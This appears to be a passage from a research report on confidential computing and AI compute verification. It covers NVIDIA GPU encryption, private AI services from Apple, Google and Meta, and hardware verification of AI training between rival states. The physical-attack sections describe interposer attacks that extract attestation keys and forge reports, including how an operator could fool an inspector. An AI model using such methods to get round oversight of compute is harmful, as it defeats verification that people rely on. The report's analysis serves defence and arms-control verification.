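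### Encrypted buffers and inline encryption

The GPU cannot read the CVM's protected memory directly. NVIDIA's first solution, on its Hopper chips, was to move data through a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the operator can read:

1. The driver encrypts the data inside the CVM and writes the ciphertext into the buffer.
2. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer.
3. The GPU checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

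Results return the same way. Both sides use AES-GCM with the shared key and a counter that changes with every message, and each side keeps its own count. If the operator records message 2 and resends it after message 3, the GPU's count is already at 4. The GPU uses 4 to check the authentication tag, so the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message.

When a CVM uses a single Hopper GPU, NVIDIA's software can replace the key while the CVM is running. In August 2025, it could not do this on the newer Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs or when a CVM used eight Hopper GPUs together. In the eight-GPU mode, a customer had to restart the CVM to get new keys, so one set of keys could protect its traffic for as long as the CVM ran.

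Inline encryption avoids the time spent copying everything through a buffer. The hardware instead encrypts the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, using two industry standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets the CVM accept the GPU as part of its protected area, so the GPU can access the CVM's memory directly. IDE encrypts the data crossing the link and detects any alteration. The CPU and GPU must both support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted data through.

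### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. On Hopper, customers can put eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA calls this mode protected PCIe because it encrypts the path between the CPU and the GPUs but not NVLink. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general availability, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

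Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's documents conflict on when customers could use it on the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that up to eight Blackwell GPUs could share a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with NVLink encrypted. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per CVM and called the limit temporary.

The likely explanation is that the white paper described what the hardware could do before the software supported it. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a reply promised the feature for an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that systems with eight B200s worked with the 590 driver and "full NVLink encryption". The August notes were for the 580 driver. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it was using encrypted NVLink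 on B200 systems in production, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run confidential containers, now includes multi-GPU B200 systems.

The B300, a later Blackwell GPU, is not on that list, although a review build of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* includes it. NVIDIA states elsewhere that the B300 supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink, and it has published performance tests of the B300 in confidential mode. So the B300 can run in this mode, but customers should check whether NVIDIA supports their combination of hardware and software.

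It is less clear which Blackwell GPUs can use inline encryption between the CPU and the GPU. Cankaya claims that the B200 can't, because it has PCIe 5.0, which lacks native TDISP support, and that only the B300 officially supports PCIe 6.0. However, NVIDIA's description of the Rubin platform lists PCIe 6 for Blackwell without distinguishing between the B200 and the B300. Nertney and Mandakolathur expected the B200 to get inline encryption "in the future", with a compatible CPU. The B200 still used bounce buffers in August 2025.

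NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, with its own Grace CPUs. NVIDIA says these racks are used for many of today's largest AI deployments, but its CPU comparison lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, implies that the larger Grace systems do support it. This is weak evidence, especially since the list of supported platforms names only AMD and Intel CPUs.

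Vera Rubin NVL72, the next rack system, is supposed to close this gap. It combines 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's new Vera CPUs in a single protected area and encrypts traffic over NVLink, over the links between CPUs and GPUs, and over the PCIe connections to other devices. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat, which later described its chips as in full production. Customers may not yet be able to switch on the rack-scale mode, however. NVIDIA's product page includes Rubin among the supported platforms, but the list for confidential containers has no Rubin system.

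| System | GPUs in one CVM or protected area | Path between CPU and GPU | NVLink | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted buffers | Not used | Released |
| Hopper, protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted buffers | Plaintext | Released |
| Blackwell B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted buffers in August 2025, with inline encryption planned | Encrypted | Released for one GPU by August 2025 and for several GPUs later |
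| Blackwell B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, method not stated | Encrypted | Tested by NVIDIA, but missing from the current list for containers |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted directly | Encrypted | Announced, with chips in production; release of the rack-scale mode unconfirmed |

### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA measured the overhead on a B300 system running Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights. It ran the model in the same virtual machine set-up with confidential computing on and off, and changed the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows how much throughput, the number of tokens per second from each GPU, fell with the feature on:

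| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The performance loss averaged about 4% and exceeded 2% in 12 of the 14 settings, although NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance". NVIDIA attributes the overhead mainly to the extra time needed to submit each piece of work to the GPU, and partly to slower transfers between the CPU and GPU. Small pieces of work slow down more, which may be why the short prompts lost more performance on average.

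These results come from NVIDIA, the seller, which had also adapted the software to reduce the overhead. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to first token, but its table does not include this. The test covered one model on one kind of system and did not include training. A 4% loss would probably not deter a company that wants the protection, but the result can't be applied to a training run that spans many racks.

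### Where the protection stops

A large training run needs more GPUs than fit in one protected area, even with Vera Rubin. Its traffic leaves the rack through network cards, which NVLink encryption does not cover. NVIDIA says the ConnectX-9 cards in Vera Rubin systems can encrypt traffic between GPUs with IPsec or PSP, but doesn't say who would hold the keys. If software inside the protected area sets up the keys, the operator might have no access to them. But Vera Rubin also has a separate processor, BlueField-4, that lets the operator control networking, storage and security independently of the customer's software. An operator that used BlueField-4 to manage the encryption could presumably log the keys.

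In the August 2025 driver, confidential mode was also incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's version of the direct transfers between network cards and accelerators that AI clusters rely on. This made confidential mode unattractive for training across several servers.

Storage is also outside the protected area. According to the automatically generated summary of NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, confidential containers do not cover network and storage security outside the enclave. The model's owner can encrypt the weights before storing them, and a key server then gives the CVM the decryption key only after successful attestation. The owner would normally keep this key while it uses the stored copy, so the owner could later decrypt a recording of the weights crossing the storage network.

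An inspector would therefore find different conditions on different stretches:

| Stretch | What the operator sees on the wire | Who has the keys | Can anyone decrypt a recording later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Ciphertext | The CVM and the GPU | No, once both have destroyed the keys |
| GPU to GPU in Hopper's protected PCIe mode | Plaintext | No keys needed | Yes, anyone can read it |
| GPU to GPU with encrypted NVLink | Ciphertext | Presumably only the protected hardware and software | No, once they have destroyed the keys |
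| Rack to rack | Plaintext or ciphertext, depending on the set-up | Software in the protected area or the operator | Only if it was plaintext or the key holder saved the keys |
| Storage to CVM | Ciphertext, if the model's owner encrypted the files | The owner, and the CVM after attestation | Yes, with the owner's key |

### What this means for an inspector

Suppose an inspector records encrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU in March, and asks the cloud company in June what its customer was computing. Even if the company has the same ciphertext and a complete record of the SPDM messages, it can't calculate the session keys, because the secret numbers from the Diffie-Hellman exchange existed only inside the CVM and the GPU. If the customer shut down the CVM in April, nobody, including NVIDIA, can recover the keys.

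The operator also loses other sources of information about the work. In confidential mode, NVIDIA switches off the performance counters and the chip's debugging port. Datacenter technicians usually manage servers remotely through a small separate computer on the motherboard, but the GPU sends this computer only the card's health status. The operator therefore has no GPU activity records that an inspector could use to check a declaration. The operator can still measure electricity use and see how much ciphertext crosses its links and when. It can also cut off the customer's power or network connection at any time.

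Unlike the operator, an AI lab that rents the machines and runs its software inside the CVM handles prompts and answers as plaintext and can store them. In what NVIDIA calls confidential bare metal, the lab runs and verifies dedicated machines itself, while the infrastructure provider remains outside the protected area. An agreement that covered only the site's operator would therefore require disclosure from a company that has no plaintext to disclose, so the lab would have to be a prover too. But without the session keys, nobody could check the lab's records against the ciphertext recorded on the internal links.

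If the user's TLS connection also ends inside the CVM, the lab's software, and not the operator, would have to log its session keys.

### Ways round the missing keys

The simplest solution is to run without confidential computing. The operator can then store plaintext or session keys, as an inspection with network taps requires, but customers lose their technical protection against the operator. Cankaya points out that most privacy-focused AI services already protect customers by other means, such as not logging requests, erasing data immediately and encrypting saved conversations. These measures work if the company is honest and its staff obey the rules. A malicious administrator could still read prompts from memory or copy a customer's model, and the customer might never find out. On NVIDIA's platform for confidential containers, all GPUs in a server must use the same mode, so an agreement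 could ban confidential mode on some servers and allow it on others.

A second possibility is to keep the memory protected and leave only the tapped links in plaintext. Hopper's protected PCIe mode similarly leaves NVLink in plaintext, though for speed rather than inspection. An administrator who controlled only the hypervisor still could not read the CVM's memory, but the customer would lose protection against an operator that attached its own equipment to a tapped link. That operator could read gradients and intermediate results on the links between GPUs, and could directly read prompts or weights on any link that carried them.

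Cankaya argues that the taps would partly make up for this loss. If they record everything that leaves the building, an operator that steals customers' data and sends it out risks discovery. This is weaker protection than encryption, because it may detect a theft only after it has happened. It also doesn't protect a customer whose data the operator reads and uses on the premises. And if the verifier checks only a random sample of the records, a small theft could easily escape notice.

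It's uncertain how well this option would work with newer hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's multi-GPU mode only with NVLink encrypted, and do not mention a setting that turns off only NVLink encryption. On the network between racks, the parties could agree not to use IPsec or PSP.

The third possibility is an intercepting device that both sides accept. Cankaya mentions such an active tap as a potential workaround, but warns that it would be more complex and probably add overhead. It would decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, like the middlebox in NIST's laboratory, and hash the plaintext for the verifier in between.

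The hardware is designed to prevent a device from intercepting traffic between the CVM and the GPU. In the SPDM session, the CVM's driver checks the GPU's identity and would reject a device in between. The driver and the attestation rules would have to recognise the intercepting device as legitimate, so NVIDIA would probably have to cooperate. Customers would still be protected against an operator who only taps the cables, but the device would be located in the operator's building and hold both the plaintext and the keys. Anyone who took control of it could read all the traffic on that link.

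Speed is another obstacle. The NVLink connections in a Vera Rubin rack can carry a total of 260 terabytes per second, about 10,000 times the combined capacity of both directions of a 100-gigabit network link. Intercepting all of that traffic seems unrealistic. The device would be more practical at the facility boundary, where there is far less traffic, but there it would have to intercept users' TLS connections. Users' software would have to accept the device as the end of the connection, and users could no longer be sure that only the enclave can read what they send.

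The parties could run the inspection software inside the CVM, where the data are already plaintext, instead of intercepting the traffic. The customer would not have to expose anything to the operator, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust the chip's manufacturer and its attestation enough to rely on the result.

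## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other private AI services: encryption that ends inside the enclave

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services that use confidential computing to keep users' requests private from the company itself. Each request stays encrypted until it reaches an enclave whose contents the company's staff are not meant to be able to read. In an ordinary AI service, a provider that controls the hardware and software can read all the prompts and answers (*OpenPcc*, 2026).

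Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's post presenting the design, identifies the load balancer as a weak point of ordinary services. A load balancer distributes requests among servers and, like a CDN's edge, often terminates TLS. An engineer troubleshooting one could end up logging thousands of users' requests.

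### A request through Private Cloud Compute

According to Apple, a request takes this route:

1. The device puts together the prompt, the name of the model it wants and some settings, and encrypts them with a payload key.
2. It asks Apple's load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer returns a group of nodes that are probably free.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation. The software that the node is running must match a release in a public log.
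4. The device encrypts the payload key to the public keys of the nodes that pass.
5. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
6. The load balancer forwards the request to a node, which decrypts it, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The load balancer has no key that can decrypt the request. If a TLS connection ends there, an engineer who logs the decrypted traffic still sees the request as ciphertext. The engineer can read the metadata needed to choose a node, such as the type of model, and a single-use credential. Apple signs this credential without seeing it (a blind signature), so it can later verify the credential but cannot tell whom it signed it for.

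The relay knows the user's address but can't read the request, which it passes to Apple without the address. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and points out that they could collude with Apple to identify a user and route her requests to a compromised node. Without such collusion, an attacker who had taken over one node could decrypt only the small share of requests that devices happened to encrypt for it.

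Each node's private key is kept in its Secure Enclave, a security processor that lets the node use the key but not copy it. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to inspect a running server, including remote shells and debuggers. There is also no general logging, and only predefined logs and metrics that Apple has reviewed can leave the node. The node can't load additional code while it is running. It generates new random keys for its data disk at every restart, so anything written to the disk earlier becomes unreadable.

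### What outsiders can check

Apple could still write software that copied every prompt, but the public log is meant to stop it from running that software secretly. Each entry contains the hashes of a software release, nobody can remove an entry without detection, and users' devices refuse to send data to a node whose software is not in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the entry, or when the update becomes available if that is sooner. A harmful release could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although they would know the release existed.

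Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for examining the releases. Researchers can run the node software on a Mac with a simulated Secure Enclave and demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. They can also read the source code of some components, including the one that filters logs. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run their own code on a node. Apple (2026) has also published a SOC 3 report, a standard report on a company's internal controls, that covers how it sets up PCC servers.

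All these checks rely on the node's attestation being genuine. In its review *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could presumably certify a fake node as running a published release.

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's datacenters, which required other companies' hardware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists Intel processors, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. It also describes open-source host software that Apple and Google built so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds that attestation for components that could leak user data depends on at least two separate vendors. A single dishonest manufacturer should therefore be unable to fake it,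 which partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, though Apple alone still approves the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. A phone opens an encrypted channel to a front-end server, which runs in an enclave on an AMD processor and decrypts the request there. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the request then travels over ALTS, Google's internal encryption protocol, to the TPUs that run the model. Google describes the TPUs' protection as comparable to that of a conventional enclave, though the TPUs are not one themselves.

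Google's own systems control who can use the front end's private key. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the design that the security firm NCC Group did for Google, describes a service called Keystore that holds this key, while the phone has the matching public key. Keystore uses the private key on a server's behalf only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, which coordinates the tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

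Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee. Data could reach outsiders only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by having Borg Prime approve a front end that copies requests. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google designs the TPUs that have to process the plaintext. Google would have to make this change in advance, because the phone and the front end use a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the key in Keystore should not decrypt recordings of earlier sessions.

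The review took 100 person-days but left out the AMD platform and the phone apps. Anderson and colleagues also had to accept Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data. Other outsiders could check less. In November 2025 Google published hashes of the programs in a ledger, but it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence only in later releases.

Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted between users and Meta's servers normally can't read them. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes two layers of encryption. The outer layer extends from the phone, through a relay run by Fastly, to a gateway at Meta, which removes it. The inner layer is a TLS connection that continues through the gateway and ends inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

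The CVM generates a new key pair for each connection request. The AMD processor then signs an attestation report that covers the public key and a random number from the phone's first message. The phone checks this report and a signature from Cloudflare confirming that the software is in a log Cloudflare maintains. No key service is involved, because the private key never has to leave the CVM that made it. Google Cloud offers its customers a similar method. According to its *Confidential AI model serving*, the private key disappears when the software shuts down.

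Meta gives the logged programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps its models and system prompts private and gives outsiders only hashes of them. Its log is also simpler than Apple's. Meta acknowledges that the log lacks the tree of hashes that usually lets outsiders verify that nobody has rewritten such a log, so they have to rely more on Cloudflare.

| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
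|---|---|---|---|
| Where decryption happens | On the node that runs the model | In the front-end enclave, then in each protected server that handles the request | In the CVM that receives the request, then in each CVM that runs a model |
| Who controls the key, and on what condition | The node's Secure Enclave; the device encrypts to the key only if the node's software is in the log | Keystore; it uses the key for a server that Borg Prime has approved after attestation | The CVM; the phone accepts its key only after checking the attestation and the log |
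| What outsiders can inspect | Published software, some source code and research tools | Hashes of the programs and a summary of NCC Group's review | Programs for eligible researchers, hashes of models and prompts, and a public audit |

Some data on Meta's system is still readable outside the CVM. If a question needs current information, the model can send Meta up to five plaintext search queries of at most 100 characters each, which Meta passes to a search engine. Users can switch this off. The NVLink connections between Hopper GPUs are also unencrypted. Meta considers this risk limited because the links are so fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them.

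### The weights are a second secret

An AI service may want to hide its model, as well as the user's data, from the company that hosts it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out what three parties want. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the user and the service provider. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider, usually a cloud company, wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it can't see their secrets.

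A system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user, since a developer whose software runs inside the enclave can still log her prompts. Unless she can check what the software does with her data, she has to trust the model owner, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out.

As on NVIDIA's platform, a key service can release the key to the encrypted weights only after attestation. If the cloud company runs this service, the model owner depends on it to refuse enclaves that the owner hasn't approved. If the accelerator supports attestation, it can get the key directly, and the CPU only forwards ciphertext. Alternatively, an enclave on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, but the operator then has two enclaves to protect.

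For the most dangerous models, the RAND report behind the SL5 standard calls for a stricter setup, with the key generated inside the enclave and kept there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of such a model may want to make the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training, so that no employee could copy them.

This affects audits in which a verification facility reruns the declared model. If the owner uses a key service, the owner could approve the facility's enclave, and the facility could then load the model without showing the weights to the verifier. If the key can't leave the original enclave, the audit would have to take place there.

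### Which services use these designs?

Apple's use is the broadest of the three, because PCC is the regular route for Apple Intelligence requests that go to Apple's cloud models. Google began with two Pixel phone features, the suggestion tool Magic Cue and the Recorder app, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Their use of the service doesn't show that the ordinary Gemini chatbot works the same way. Developers can build their own version on rented Google Cloud servers, with an app that sends prompts over a TLS connection that ends inside an attested enclave.

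Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) listed message summaries and writing suggestions as the first uses. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that private conversations with Meta's chatbot now use this hardware too. These are specific WhatsApp features and don't show how Meta handles AI requests in its other apps.

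It is unclear whether Claude or ChatGPT uses anything similar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a reference design, but Anthropic may not serve Claude this way. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Cloudflare, whose edge probably decrypts the traffic. If it does, the app would have to encrypt prompts a second time, as Apple's devices do, to keep them hidden until they reached an enclave.

These designs also limit what a chatbot can do. Meta's servers don't keep earlier messages, so the phone has to send the whole conversation again with each new question. A service that stores chat histories on its servers would need another way to keep its staff from reading them.

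### No records for an inspector

If an inspector asked Apple for last month's prompts, Apple couldn't supply them. The nodes have deleted them, and a network tap would have recorded ciphertext that only the nodes' Secure Enclaves could open. Apple could release new software that kept records, but it would have to put that software in the public log, and the software would capture only later requests. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to decide, before the traffic occurs, what the enclaves should keep.

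The software in the enclave could encrypt a copy of each request and answer with a public key chosen by the parties, and store the copies outside the enclave. The verification facility could hold the private key, or the prover and the verifier could each hold part of it, so that neither could read anything alone. The software could also keep a random sample of a few thousand records a day and delete the rest. Users could see from the published software how many records it keeps and for whom.

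But a service that did this would break its central promise. Apple requires that nobody but the user can access the data, and that none of it remains after the response, even in logs. An encrypted log would also require a long-lived key. Random selection would limit the damage if that key leaked, but anyone who obtained it could still read every stored record.

Users could keep the records instead. WhatsApp lets people export a report of their requests to Private Processing, with the messages, the response and the attestation of every CVM involved. Reporting is off by default, and WhatsApp redacts messages that are no longer available. As Meta describes the reports, the attestation covers the hardware and software but not the conversation, so the text is no better as evidence than any other saved transcript. The reports would also leave out anything the operator ran for its own purposes.

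Statistics would expose less than either kind of record. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, but software inside Meta's CVMs reports how busy the GPUs are, how much memory they use and how much power they draw. An inspector could compare these figures with the number of requests to see whether the declared work explains the load. The enclave would have to sign the figures, because otherwise the operator could change them once they left the enclave. Google can also collect statistics that are designed to prevent anyone from singling out an individual user.

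The enclave could also check the content and report only the result. According to Anderson and colleagues, Private AI Compute already has a safety module, in its own enclave, that checks answers against Google's policies. An agreed rule could run in the same place and count violations. As with zero-knowledge middleboxes, a reliable rule would be hard to write, and users might object to any result leaving the enclave. Meta deliberately hides even the amount of traffic that goes to models that classify messages, so that it can't infer the results.

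### Proof of which code ran

Attestation reports, which contain no prompts, are the most natural thing for these services to offer a verifier. An operator could archive every report and show which software each server was running. Apple's nodes can't load extra code, so if a published release can only serve models, a node that attested to running it was not training one. Meta's log also includes a hash of the model file. A verifier who had the hash of a declared model could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the server had loaded that exact model.

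But attestation covers only the machines that provide it, and a secret training run would use other machines. A verifier would still have to count the accelerators in the building and account for each one. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware for PCC on Google's cloud, which would help account for that fleet but not for the rest of the datacenter.

A server can also pass attestation while running code that the attestation doesn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of Meta's system that found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded settings after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious insider could have used a setting to load code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

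Another flaw let an attacker reuse an old attestation. The attestation report contained no timestamp or random number from the phone, so someone who had broken into one CVM and copied its keys and attestation could have set up a fake server anywhere, and phones would have trusted it. The report now includes a random number from the phone to prevent this. An inspector who collected attestations would also need to supply a new random number for each check.

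Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before the launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system, not to the idea of enclaves, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. An inspector would have more reason to worry about such gaps than a WhatsApp user, because the operator he is checking could leave one on purpose. He would need the complete software, including the settings, and a way to build it himself and get the same hashes. Meta does not yet fully provide this.

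## Physical attacks on enclaves and the dispute over trusting them

The security of NVIDIA's confidential mode and the private AI services depends on a datacenter operator being unable to read an enclave's memory or fake its attestation. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone who can open a server can do both on common Intel and AMD machines, with equipment costing about $1,000 or less. This matters more to an inspector than to most cloud customers, because the operator he is checking owns the building and the machines.

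### What the researchers obtained

The 2025 attacks all used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing them to memory, so the interposer sees only ciphertext. But on the affected servers, the same data at the same memory address always produce the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call this a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs. Those protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel changed the encryption to cover up to a terabyte. The newer server designs also lack the earlier protection against someone altering the ciphertext or putting back an old copy.

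| Attack | Memory type | Protections affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to SGX enclave memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's attestation | Attestation keys and other private keys | Under $1,000 |

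SGX, Intel's older technology, isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM is an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It lets an attacker change an enclave's data as well as read it, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic, but it obtained the keys a machine uses to sign its attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that an attacker could then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

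TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They took an attestation key from an Intel server with the highest trust rating and used it to sign false reports for SGX and TDX. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD had added a feature that hides the CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory wires.

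Chuang and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's protection indirectly, by forging the CPU's attestation report and presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. They did not report reading the GPU's own memory, but an operator could use the same method to get the key to a model's weights from a service that releases it after attestation, and then copy the model.

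Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption with an update, so current Intel processors will probably remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

*Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which the firmware that starts the server misconfigures the part of the processor that routes data to memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host could read a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Because cloud companies control this firmware, AMD's threat model (its list of the attackers a product should withstand) treats it as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as out of scope.

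The researchers also wanted to study Intel's equivalent safeguard but found it proprietary and undocumented, so the lack of a similar published attack on Intel is weak evidence that its design is safer. NVIDIA's design is also hard to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a proprietary and highly complex system that had to be reconstructed before it could be tested.

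### What the chipmakers replied

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper, which excluded such attacks from its memory encryption's protections. It said it would not request an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position and confirmed that the research covered its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no fixes, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. NVIDIA also excludes them, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

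Schneier (2025) rejected this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers did state the exclusion in their technical documents. But many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, which has physical access to every server. With physical attacks excluded, an enclave still protects a customer from the company's remote administrators, but not from a technician with the right equipment.

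Intel's newer processors have a mode that detects altered memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM but does not claim that it stops passive observation. AMD has gone further than its threat model requires by fixing a different flaw that also needed physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the fixes, which date from December 2025. AMD presumably made them because it could correct the flaw in firmware.

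### Why this matters more in an inspection

A commercial cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. It would risk losing its customers, and its technicians would have to keep quiet. A state hiding a forbidden training run would have the motive and the staff, and it could practise on identical servers bought on the open market. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier's post, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. In either case, an operator could easily carry it out between two visits by an inspector.

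A stolen attestation key causes more damage than stolen data because it can be used on other machines. According to the forum post, the researchers forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. An operator that extracted one key could send an inspector reports that pass verification from servers with no working enclave. The operator could take the key from a spare machine elsewhere, without opening a server at the inspected site.

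The attacks also weaken an operator's claim that it cannot supply an enclave's keys. The operator could perhaps extract them during a session, then read data it tells inspectors it cannot access. But the attacks don't help decrypt old recordings of traffic once both ends have destroyed their session keys.

### Running the checks inside the chip

Despite these weaknesses, some researchers want to use enclaves for inspection, because an enclave could examine the plaintext without giving anyone the data or the keys. Baker and colleagues outline how this could work on the prover's own accelerators:

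1. The prover loads a job, labels it as training or inference, and states where the weights and data will be in memory.
2. System software that both sides have agreed on compares these labels with the code and data that the chip is processing.
3. The software runs the agreed tests, such as a safety evaluation of the model, and the chip signs a certificate with the result.
4. The chip adds one to a counter that the prover cannot reset.
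5. The verifier collects the certificates and asks for the counter's value, sending a fresh random number to rule out an old answer.

If the prover deletes a certificate, the number of certificates no longer matches the counter. The hardware also needs secure boot, which prevents the prover from starting the chip with other software. Ordinary confidential computing proves which software is running only when someone asks, but a verifier needs the agreed software to be present all the time.

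Baker and colleagues treat this as one of six approaches and don't think current chips are ready for it. The case for it depends on several premises, some of which both sides of the dispute accept.

The least controversial claim is that a test can give a useful answer without revealing secrets. A program that can output only "pass" or "fail" has very little room to leak a model. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Both sides wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence about how well such a system would withstand a hostile prover.

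Supporters also assume that it is best to observe a computation from inside the chip, because a verifier with a network tap has to infer what happened there. Cankaya would answer that rerunning random samples of the recorded traffic is enough. This argument is stronger for a chatbot than for training, which may leave little trace at a boundary tap.

Even software running inside the chip has to determine what the data are. A prover could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary input, or write code that hides its purpose. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. An enclave can prove that the checking program ran, but not that the program could detect such deception.

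### Can rival states trust the same chip?

The main disagreement is over whether both sides can trust the hardware. If China had to accept certificates from NVIDIA chips in an American datacenter, it would depend on NVIDIA for every step of the attestation, from the keys in the chips to the list of known-good measurements. With NVIDIA's secret help, the US government could falsify the certificates without anyone opening a server. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's accelerators in China.

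Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this dependence. The maker could disclose the relevant parts of its design, and the verifier could strip randomly chosen chips layer by layer and compare each layer with the design under an electron microscope. The two states could also revoke the signing key the maker uses to approve firmware and give that authority to a party they had agreed on. They could create the list of correct measurements together instead of accepting the maker's.

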